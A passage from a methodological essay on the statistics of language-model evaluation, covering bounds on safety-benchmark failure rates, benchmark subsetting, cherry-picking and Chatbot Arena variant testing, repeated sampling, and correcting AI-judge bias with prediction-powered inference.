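Kaur gives a bound of about one in 174 for 520 prompts, the size of the widely used safety benchmark AdvBench. A model with that failure rate would fail about 5,700 times a day if it handled a million similar requests daily.

The 3 in the rule of three depends on the confidence level. A 99% bound is about 4.6/n, since ln(0.01) is about −4.6. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 3.7/n, because it leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail. Papers should state the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. A single observed failure would raise the one-sided 95% bound for 520 prompts only from about 0.6% to 0.9%.

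The rule also applies to subgroups, but the bound is much weaker. If the 520 prompts cover ten types of harm equally, observing no failures gives an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate for each type.

The bound covers only failures that the test would have detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a result of zero. If a grader misses half of all harmful responses and detects none in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is about 1.2%, twice what it would be if the grader caught them all.

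### Which harm rates a clean result can bear on

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, that a model's harm rate is p or that it is half of p. Kaur chose a halving because it is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. Dividing the chance of a clean result under the lower rate by the chance under the higher one gives the strength of the evidence:

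likelihood ratio = ( (1 − p/2) / (1 − p) )ⁿ

For 520 prompts and a harm rate of either 1% or 0.5%, the ratio is 13.7. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. For rates ten times lower, the ratio is only 1.3:

| Harm rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 10 |
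|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 | 50% | 460,514 |

The required number of prompts is roughly 4.6/p, so a harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts. Even a ratio of 2 takes more than 100,000 prompts when the harm rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers need other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks of the same kind.

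Kaur also argues against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, because a few hundred prompts are enough to provide useful information about a harm that occurs once in a hundred responses. For example, one harmful response in 520 prompts favours a rate of one in a thousand over one in a hundred, because the higher rate would produce about five. But a model with the lower rate would produce no harmful responses in 59% of such tests.

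### When the prompts are not independent

Kaur's calculation and the rule of three both assume roughly independent trials. Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates, ten from each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 274, so the rule of three gives a bound of about 1.1%. Kaur warns that substituting the effective sample size is only approximate, because the design effect describes variances and not the chance of seeing no failures. The recommended alternative is a model in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, which gives a bound of about 0.8% with the same correlation. If prompts from one template always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 52 trials and the bound would be 5.6%.

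When no failures are observed, every score is the same, so researchers can't estimate the correlation or tell which of these bounds is right. They have to estimate the correlation from earlier models that did fail, as Qiu proposes, or report how the bound changes over a plausible range of correlations.

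## When can a subset stand in for the full dataset, and when does its choice decide the winner?

A random subset gives an unbiased estimate of the score on the full dataset, with an error that depends on the subset's size. Algorithms that pick informative questions can give more accurate estimates than random sampling, but mainly when the subset has fewer than about 250 questions and the tested models resemble earlier models. The choice of subset can decide the winner when researchers filter the data in a way that favours one method, or pick cases after seeing the results.

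| How researchers get the subset | What they do | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | give every case the same chance of selection | the full dataset |
| Stratified draw | draw at random within groups, such as subjects | the full dataset, if each group keeps its weight |
| Algorithmic selection | let software pick cases that were informative about earlier models | the full dataset, if new models behave like earlier ones |
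| Filtering or choice | keep the cases that meet a rule or suit a purpose | only cases like the ones they kept |

### Random and stratified draws

Suppose that a benchmark has N questions and researchers draw k of them at random without replacement. The drawn scores are slightly negatively correlated, because drawing an easy question leaves fewer easy ones. A draw of all N questions has no sampling error, so if each score has variance σ² and each pair of scores has covariance c, then Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0 and c = −σ²/(N − 1). Adding up the variances and covariances for k questions, as for clusters, gives:

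standard error = (σ / √k) × √( (N − k) / (N − 1) )

The second factor is the *finite-population correction*. It matters only when the subset is a large share of the benchmark. For 400 questions and a score of 50%:

| Questions in the full benchmark | 95% margin around the full-benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points |
| 14,042 | 4.8 points |
| unlimited | 4.9 points |

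The correction applies only to claims about this benchmark, such as what a model would score on all 500 questions. Claims about new prompts or users need the uncorrected margin, because the benchmark is only a sample of those. If a team runs all 500 questions, the margin is zero for the benchmark but still 4.4 points for prompts in general.

A stratified draw fixes the number of cases from each group, so differences between groups no longer add to the sampling error. If each group has the same share of the subset as of the full dataset, the sampling variance falls by a proportion equal to the intraclass correlation. With the correlation of 0.40 that Qiu found on MATH-500, stratifying by subject and difficulty would reduce the standard error by about 23%.

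Weighting groups equally when their sizes differ can have the opposite effect. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined a score that gives equal weight to two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 questions and the maths test GSM8K with 1,319. In one family of models, GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the score's sampling variance. Such a score is much less precise than its total of more than 15,000 questions suggests.

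Even a properly drawn random subset can be unusually easy or hard. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that random subsets usually give small errors but occasionally large ones. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so an easy subset raises all their scores, and testing more models does not average the error away. But when researchers compare two models on the same subset, much of this shared error cancels.

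### How tinyBenchmarks estimates a full score from 100 questions

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, tried to estimate a model's score on a large benchmark from about 100 well-chosen questions. For MMLU, they started with public records of which questions 395 language models had answered correctly, and used three quarters of those models to choose the questions. They fitted an item response theory (IRT) model, a tool from educational testing, to the records:

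probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(β − α·θ))

Here θ is a list of a model's abilities, α measures how much each ability helps on a question, and a higher β makes the question harder. An algorithm sorts the questions into 100 groups, putting those with similar α and β together, and picks the question nearest the centre of each group as its anchor. A new model answers only the anchors, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group.

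Polo and colleagues also used the 100 answers to estimate the new model's abilities. The IRT model uses these estimates to predict the new model's answers to the remaining questions. The final estimate is a weighted average of the anchor score and a score that includes these predictions. The anchor score gets more weight when there are more anchors, or when the IRT model's predictions for earlier models were less accurate.

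Polo and colleagues estimated full MMLU scores from 100 selected questions, with an average error of about 2 points. Among 99 test models, the error exceeded 4 points only for one very weak model. With 100 random questions and a score near 50%, the average error would be 4.0 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 400 questions. Good selection therefore reduced the error about as much as quadrupling a random sample would.

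That advantage does not hold on every benchmark. Ling and colleagues compared methods on 44 text benchmarks, using 10% of the questions in each. The average error was 3.3 points for tinyBenchmarks and 3.2 for random draws. Their own method, BestRand, runs a few cheap models on a pool of questions, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the one that best reproduces those models' average scores. It reduced the average error to 2.7 points, mostly by avoiding unlucky draws.

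### Can a small subset rank two similar models?

A subset that estimates each model's score to within 2 points can still put two models in the wrong order. If it overrates the weaker model by 2 points and underrates the stronger one by 2, it reverses a true gap of 3 points. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore measures how often a subset ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark.

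The study used published results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. Each of its 50 trials randomly split the models into source models, which helped select the questions, and target models, whose ranking the subset was used to predict. The study grouped pairs of target models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in half-point steps, and recorded how often the subset ranked the pairs correctly. The *minimum detectable ability difference* (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which the subset ranks pairs correctly at least 80% of the time.

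With ten questions, none of the methods tested could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. (The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard.) The best method was Anchor Points, which groups questions by how confident earlier models were in the right answers. The others did much worse. On MMLU, the smallest difference that could be ranked reliably (the MDAD) was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random draws.

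Larger subsets narrowed the differences between methods. On BIG-Bench Hard, the MDAD of tinyBenchmarks fell from 16 points with ten questions to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. Random sampling became competitive at around 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks, with an MDAD of 2 points or less. Anchor Points was the worst method on MMLU-Pro at 1,000 questions. Nearly half of its groups there contained a single question, and the largest tenth of the groups contained half of all the questions.

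On GPQA, random sampling caught up at 200 questions, but this is weaker evidence because Yauney and colleagues had split each benchmark in half before selecting questions, leaving a pool of only about 224. Drawing 200 questions from a pool that small reduces the standard error by two thirds through the finite-population correction alone.

The MDAD is also more lenient than the minimum detectable difference used in power calculations. Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true gap of 0.84 standard errors, while finding a significant difference 80% of the time requires 2.80 standard errors. If a subset of 250 questions has an MDAD of 2 points, the true gap would have to be about 6.7 points for a significance test to detect it 80% of the time.

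The study comes closest to comparing variants of one model when it compares 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the model pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other.

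Yauney and colleagues also tested whether the selected questions predicted rankings on the half of the benchmark not used for selection. The questions did almost as well there when the method selected from the whole benchmark, and slightly worse when it selected from each subject separately.

Scores are harder to predict for models stronger than those used to fit the prediction method. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). Taking a random sample and predicting the missing answers with a regression beat most of the other methods. But all the methods relied on new models resembling old ones, and for stronger models, few beat simply averaging the scores on a random sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails at the frontier, where it would be most useful. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just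 Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), nearly all the structured methods did worse than a random-sample average when fitted to weaker models and tested on the top 30% of models.

Polo and colleagues found that most methods still worked on newer models. Their newer models were the most recent quarter of those on record, and some were released within three weeks of one another, so they may have differed less from the older ones. For a new alignment method meant to change how a model behaves, a random sample of several hundred cases is the safer choice.

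### Filtering changes the question

Researchers often filter a dataset to remove errors or uninformative cases. If the filter selects for something the methods handle differently, their scores no longer reflect performance on the original dataset.

For example, suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 preference pairs. Judges agree about 800 of them and disagree about the other 200. A general reward model and a personalized one have these accuracies:

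| | 800 agreed pairs | 200 contested pairs | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 85% | 50% | 78.0% |
| Personalized model | 82% | 60% | 77.6% |

The personalized model wins by 10 points on the contested pairs but loses by 0.4 points on the full dataset. Both results are correct, but the first describes contested cases and the second the mix of cases in the dataset. PersonalRewardBench, a test set for personalized reward models, uses a filter of this kind. Such a filter makes sense for studying whether a model can learn individual tastes, but a paper should report how many cases the filter removed and how the methods did on them.

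Contested cases may also have less reliable labels, since judges can disagree because of a mistake as well as a difference in taste. Selecting cases based on the answers of one of the compared methods is even worse. If a team keeps only the cases its baseline got wrong, the baseline scores 0%, and any method that gets at least one right looks better.

Examples that separate models well do not necessarily represent the full benchmark. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested ways of selecting a subset of the roughly 16,000 examples used to evaluate 18 audio models. Scores on the 50 examples where models' scores varied most had a correlation of 0.72 with full-benchmark scores, compared with 0.86 for 50 random examples. The best selection method reached 0.93.

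Gan and colleagues then compared the scores with ratings from people who had talked to seven of the models. Both the selected subsets and the full benchmark had a correlation of only 0.85 with user satisfaction, so the subsets that matched the full benchmark also reproduced its mismatch with users. With seven models, though, the usual 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.98, so the size of the mismatch is very uncertain.

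Researchers sometimes create a hard subset because strong models all score highly on the full set. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about rules, includes one to make testing cheaper and differences between models easier to see. It reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 44.4% on one set of numerical problems, with an interval of nearly 16 points on either side. A hard subset can enlarge the true gap between models, but it provides fewer cases for measuring that gap.

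### Choosing after seeing the results

Suppose a team tries ten versions of a method, each on its own 400 cases, and none is really better than the baseline. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The best result will also look like an improvement. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of ten independent values from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best win rate therefore averages about 53.85%, even though every version's true win rate is 50%.

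| Comparisons with no true difference | Chance of at least one false positive | Average of the best win rate, 400 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 23% | 52.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 64% | 54.7% |

The same thing happens if a team tests one method on 4,000 cases, divides them into ten topics of 400 and reports the topic with the highest win rate. The full sample is large enough to show that the method has little or no advantage, but the reported result comes from 400 cases chosen because they favoured the method.

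These figures assume independent comparisons. Versions tested on the same prompts usually have correlated scores, and shared luck doesn't affect their ranking. If each pair of scores has correlation r, the average inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten would average about 1.7 points above 50% instead of 3.85.

A team can avoid the problem by fixing its subset and main comparison in advance, as in preregistration. It can also choose the best version on validation data and then test it on new cases. A version with no real advantage should win about half the time on those new cases.

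### Corrections for multiple comparisons

When a paper reports m comparisons, the simplest way to make the significance tests stricter is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by m. The Holm correction detects more true differences, and both keep the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that comparison and all the remaining ones as non-significant.

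The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the reported discoveries, called the *false discovery rate*. It compares the i-th smallest of the m p-values with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and declares that comparison and every one with a smaller p-value significant. The 5% limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively correlated tests.

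In this example with five comparisons, four would be significant without a correction:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant under Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | no | 0.03 | yes |
| 0.035 | 0.0250 | no | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | no | 0.05 | no |

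Holm suits a paper with a few main claims that must each be reliable. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening many methods before a follow-up test. Neither correction removes the exaggeration in the winner's score. Both work only if the team counts every comparison it made, including unreported ones.

### What cherry-picking can achieve

Direct evidence comes mainly from other areas of machine learning, where researchers have full results for many methods and datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, while papers in that field typically use three to six. By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could have presented 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

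Choosing which datasets to report can make a worse method appear to win. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a method that discards the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. It beat the baseline on all twenty datasets its inventors chose to report, but evaluation on the full archive confirmed that it was a poor idea. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), selecting datasets from a pool of 66 made logistic regression appear to beat boosted decision trees, even though the trees were better on average.

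These studies show how much the choice of datasets can matter, but they don't measure how often researchers abuse it. An outsider usually can't tell whether a team chose its subset before or after seeing the results. *GardenBench* (2026) similarly notes that AI companies can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and withhold weaker results.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks them with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies could test many private variants on the site and publish only the best. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama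 4. Some of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

To show the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

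Arena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and that the actual gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity. It promised to label some scores "provisional" until a model had collected 2,000 new votes after release.

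The two sides disagree less about the identical copies than it seems. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a gap of 17 points is well within noise. But a company that can publish the higher score benefits from that noise. With ten equally good variants and the same standard error, the highest score would be about 17 points too high on average. Arena's estimate of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, so much of the disagreement is about how many votes each variant gets before the company chooses.

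Arena is right that new votes reduce the bias. If half of a model's votes are cast after the company chooses which variant to release, the inflation falls by about half. Arena also argues that testing helps companies find better models, and a gain from a truly better variant is not a statistical error. If the variants in the simulation differed in quality, some of the 50 points would reflect real improvement.

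Readers usually do not know how many variants a company tried, so they cannot apply a standard correction. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 correlated variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed benchmarks. Only three leads passed an ordinary one-sided significance test before any correction for hidden variants. The top model's lead would withstand about 13 to 17 hidden variants in the scenarios based on measured correlations, but not 27. They do not claim that its developer tested that many. They recommend that leaderboards ask companies for the number of candidates and a record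 of how the companies chose them.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change.

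| Source of the results | Removals that changed first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such upsets are very unlikely, so each one has a large effect on the score.

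This is a worst-case test, and removing two random votes would rarely change the winner. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a confidence interval for the gap between them would also show. Huang and colleagues found similar sensitivity in rankings based on bootstrap intervals, where removing a small share of votes could mean that a model no longer held first place alone. Any ranking with a fixed cutoff will have some models close to it.

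Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also included only six models, which may have had larger gaps between them. Its 3,355 votes cover 80 questions, about 42 per question, so even if the ranking stayed the same after many votes were removed, it could change with a different set of questions.

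## Can repeated sampling or an AI judge make up for few test cases?

Repeated sampling and AI judges can only partly make up for having few test cases. Asking a model each question many times averages out the randomness in its answers, but doesn't reduce the error from having few questions. In a standard example, this repetition cuts the variance of the score by at most two thirds. An AI judge can label thousands of extra cases cheaply, but its errors bias the result, and correcting that bias requires human labels. If the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, adding its labels helps at most about as much as doubling the number of human labels.

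### What repeated answers buy

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Let x be the model's chance of getting a particular question right. Scores vary because x differs between questions, and also because each answer involves luck. Miller splits the variance accordingly. If a model answers each of n questions K times, and each question's score is the average of its K answers:

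variance of the score = ( V + R/K ) / n

V is the variance of x between questions, and R is the average variance of a single answer around its question's x. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the contribution from R, while adding questions reduces the contributions from both.

In Miller's example, x ranges evenly from 0 to 1, so V is 1/12. A single answer has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. One answer per question therefore gives a variance of 1/(4n), and K answers multiply it by (1 + 2/K)/3. For 400 questions:

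| Answers per question | Variance compared with one answer | Standard error | Single-answer questions needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.0 points | 600 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.8 points | 800 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| unlimited | 33% | 1.4 points | 1,200 |

Sampling ten answers to each of 400 questions takes 4,000 model calls but gives only as much precision as asking 1,000 different questions once each. The gain is smaller if the model answers consistently. For example, if it has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 5% chance on the other half, repeated sampling can't reduce the variance of the average score by more than 19%.

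Sampling several answers per question can help more in a paired comparison. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions, so random variation between a model's answers to the same question makes up more of what remains. In the earlier example of detecting a 3-point difference between two models, sampling four answers per question reduces the number of questions needed from about 3,600 to 1,450. Even with unlimited answers per question, 730 questions would still be needed.

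Treating ten answers to each of 400 questions as 4,000 separate cases would give a standard error of 0.8 points, half the correct figure, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true score only about 67% of the time. Averaging the ten answers to each question and calculating the standard error from the 400 averages corrects this.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can sometimes read the model's probability for the correct option directly. This removes R without repeated sampling, but it doesn't work if the model reasons in writing before it answers.

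Miller advises against trying to reduce variance by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. In a true-or-false test where x ranges evenly from 0 to 1, every x above one half becomes 1 and every other x becomes 0. R falls to zero, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one answer at the normal temperature, and repeated sampling can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If x ranges evenly from one third to 1, the model's average score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

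### Variation between training runs

Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the data. A number called the random seed determines the data order and other random choices, so two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models. A paper that trains one model per method has a sample of one training run for each method, however many test prompts it uses.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing preference pairs at random with using an algorithm meant to pick informative ones. It trains each model with three seeds, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs. In one harmlessness test of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, the average win rate against the model before DPO was 77.1% with random pairs and 72.7% with selected pairs, with standard deviations between seeds of 2.8 and 2.2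 points. With that much variation, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by more than 3.6 points about a third of the time. Even with three runs each, the observed gap of 4.4 points has a p-value of about 0.10.

The variation was sometimes much larger. With a weaker reward model as the judge, random selection gave an average win rate of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs near 96% and one near 29% would produce those figures. A team that trained only one model would probably have seen a score near 96%, with no sign that another run could score far lower.

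Seed variation limits how small a difference between methods even a large test set can detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points between training runs, a comparison with one run per method can't reliably detect a true difference below 9.9 points, even with unlimited prompts. Five runs per method reduce this to about 5 points. Seed variation doesn't matter if the claim is about one particular trained model, such as a product, rather than the training method.

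### How judge errors bias a win rate

Suppose that people prefer method A's response in a share w of comparisons. The judge's *sensitivity* is its chance of choosing A when people prefer A, and its *specificity* is its chance of choosing B when people prefer B. The judge then reports, on average:

judge's win rate = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × (1 − specificity)

The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If people are evenly split, this judge gives A a win rate of 45% + 15%, or 60%. With 1,000 verdicts, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 57% to 63%, and more verdicts would only narrow it around the wrong value. The judge overstates A's win rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it above that.

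Solving the equation for w gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

w = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 50%. In practice, the team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from cases with human labels, which adds uncertainty. With j for the judge's win rate over N cases, s₁ for sensitivity, s₀ for specificity, and h₁ and h₀ for the numbers of human labels favouring A and B, Lee and colleagues' formula is:

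variance = [ j(1 − j)/N + w² s₁(1 − s₁)/h₁ + (1 − w)² s₀(1 − s₀)/h₀ ] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

With 1,000 judge verdicts and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected win rate has a margin of error of 10.3 points. If the team calculated the win rate from its 200 human labels alone, the margin would be 6.9 points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but it magnifies sampling error by dividing by 0.6, and it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy.

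Lee and colleagues found a similar disadvantage on Chatbot Arena data. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so. Their formula implies that a judge that is equally accurate whichever response people prefer must agree with people at least 85% of the time to improve precision, and more often if the win rate is far from 50%.

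### Prediction-powered inference

A more efficient approach is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge labels a large set of N cases. People and the judge both label a smaller set of h cases, drawn at random from the same source, which shows how far the judge is off on average:

estimate = judge's average on the N cases + average of (human label − judge's label) on the h cases

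variance = (variance of the judge's labels) / N + (variance of human label − judge's label) / h

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can make it less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight λ, which is close to zero if its verdicts are uninformative:

estimate = human average on the h cases + λ × (judge's average on the N cases − judge's average on the h cases)

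With the best λ, the variance depends on r, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. PPI++ is then as precise as this number of human labels alone:

equivalent human labels = h / ( 1 − r² × N/(N + h) )

Suppose that the judge from the earlier example picks A in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. On another 200, people prefer A in 52% and the judge picks A in 62%. The judge picks A 10 points too often, so PPI gives 60 − 10, or 50%. The judge also picks A more often in the 200 comparisons than in the 1,000, which suggests that the 200 happened to favour A slightly. PPI++, with its best λ of 0.52, therefore lowers the human figure to 52 + 0.52 × (60 − 62), or 51%.

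This judge has an r² of 0.375 when the true win rate is 50%. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judge verdicts, uncorrected | 3.0 points, around a biased value | none |
| 200 human labels alone | 6.9 points | 200 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 10.3 points | 91 |
| PPI | 6.8 points | 210 |
| PPI++ | 5.7 points | 291 |

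The thousand verdicts are worth about 91 human labels. Ten thousand would be worth about 116, and no number of verdicts would be worth more than 120.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples, and that PPI++ makes the best possible use of right-or-wrong verdicts. PPI can be biased when the human-labelled cases contain a different mix of wins and losses from the test set, but Lee and colleagues show that the older correction stays unbiased provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both.

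*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning how many human labels to collect. With plenty of judge labels, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about r². When two methods are scored separately on the same cases, r is the correlation between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their judge scores. This correlation can be low even if the judge grades each method fairly well.

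Arawjo found in simulations that an AI judge with an r² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 1.5, and one with an r² of 0.6 multiplied it by about 2.3. Below 0.2, the judge was not worth using. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per method, on randomly chosen cases. Researchers should also refine the judge's prompt on data other than these labelled cases, because a judge tuned on them will look more accurate than it is.

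### The limit on what a judge can add

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for right-or-wrong scores and verdicts, no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the value of the human labels by more than 1/(1 − r²). They also proved that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model is right, which limits the factor to two however many cases the judge labels.

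For example, if the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the true scores 90% of the time but provides no information. A real judge with 90% agreement does only a little better. The factor is 1.25 if it wrongly approves as many answers as it wrongly rejects, and 1.8 if all its errors are wrong rejections.

The theorem doesn't cover most close head-to-head comparisons, because any judge better than a coin toss agrees with people more than 50% of the time. The general limit of 1/(1 − r²) still applies, though. At a true win rate of 50%, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions needs 85% agreement to double the value of the human labels. GPT-4 agreed with experts about that often on MT-Bench, where Dorner and colleagues found factors close to two for some models but never above two. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models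 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The proof assumes that the team draws its human-labelled cases uniformly at random and knows nothing in advance about the judge's errors. Changing these assumptions leaves several ways around the limit:

- **A better judge.** If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Arawjo's factor of 2.3 also requires an r² above 0.5, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.
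- **Graded verdicts.** Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts improved the factor on MMLU, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was better than the judge.
- **Stratified sampling.** Sampling separately within groups of cases can help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.
- **Known error rates.** A team that already knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity would need no new human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into the estimate.

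The last option could save the most, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new model as on earlier ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

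Estimating separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ did best, but it still put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval excluded the true difference. On maths questions, where the two models were nearly tied and the judge was more accurate, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference.

### When the result depends on the judge

A judge can rank models wrongly even if it is usually right. Suppose researchers use a judge's answers as the answer key, and every model they test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some it misses. Better models correctly disagree with the key more often, so they score lower and the ranking is exactly reversed. Dorner and colleagues proved this for questions with two possible answers. They also found that scoring models on MMLU against Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, badly scrambled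 the order of the top ten models.

The comparison of training methods by Oh and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on the judge. These are average win rates for Qwen3 1.7B on the harmlessness task:

| Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs | Difference |
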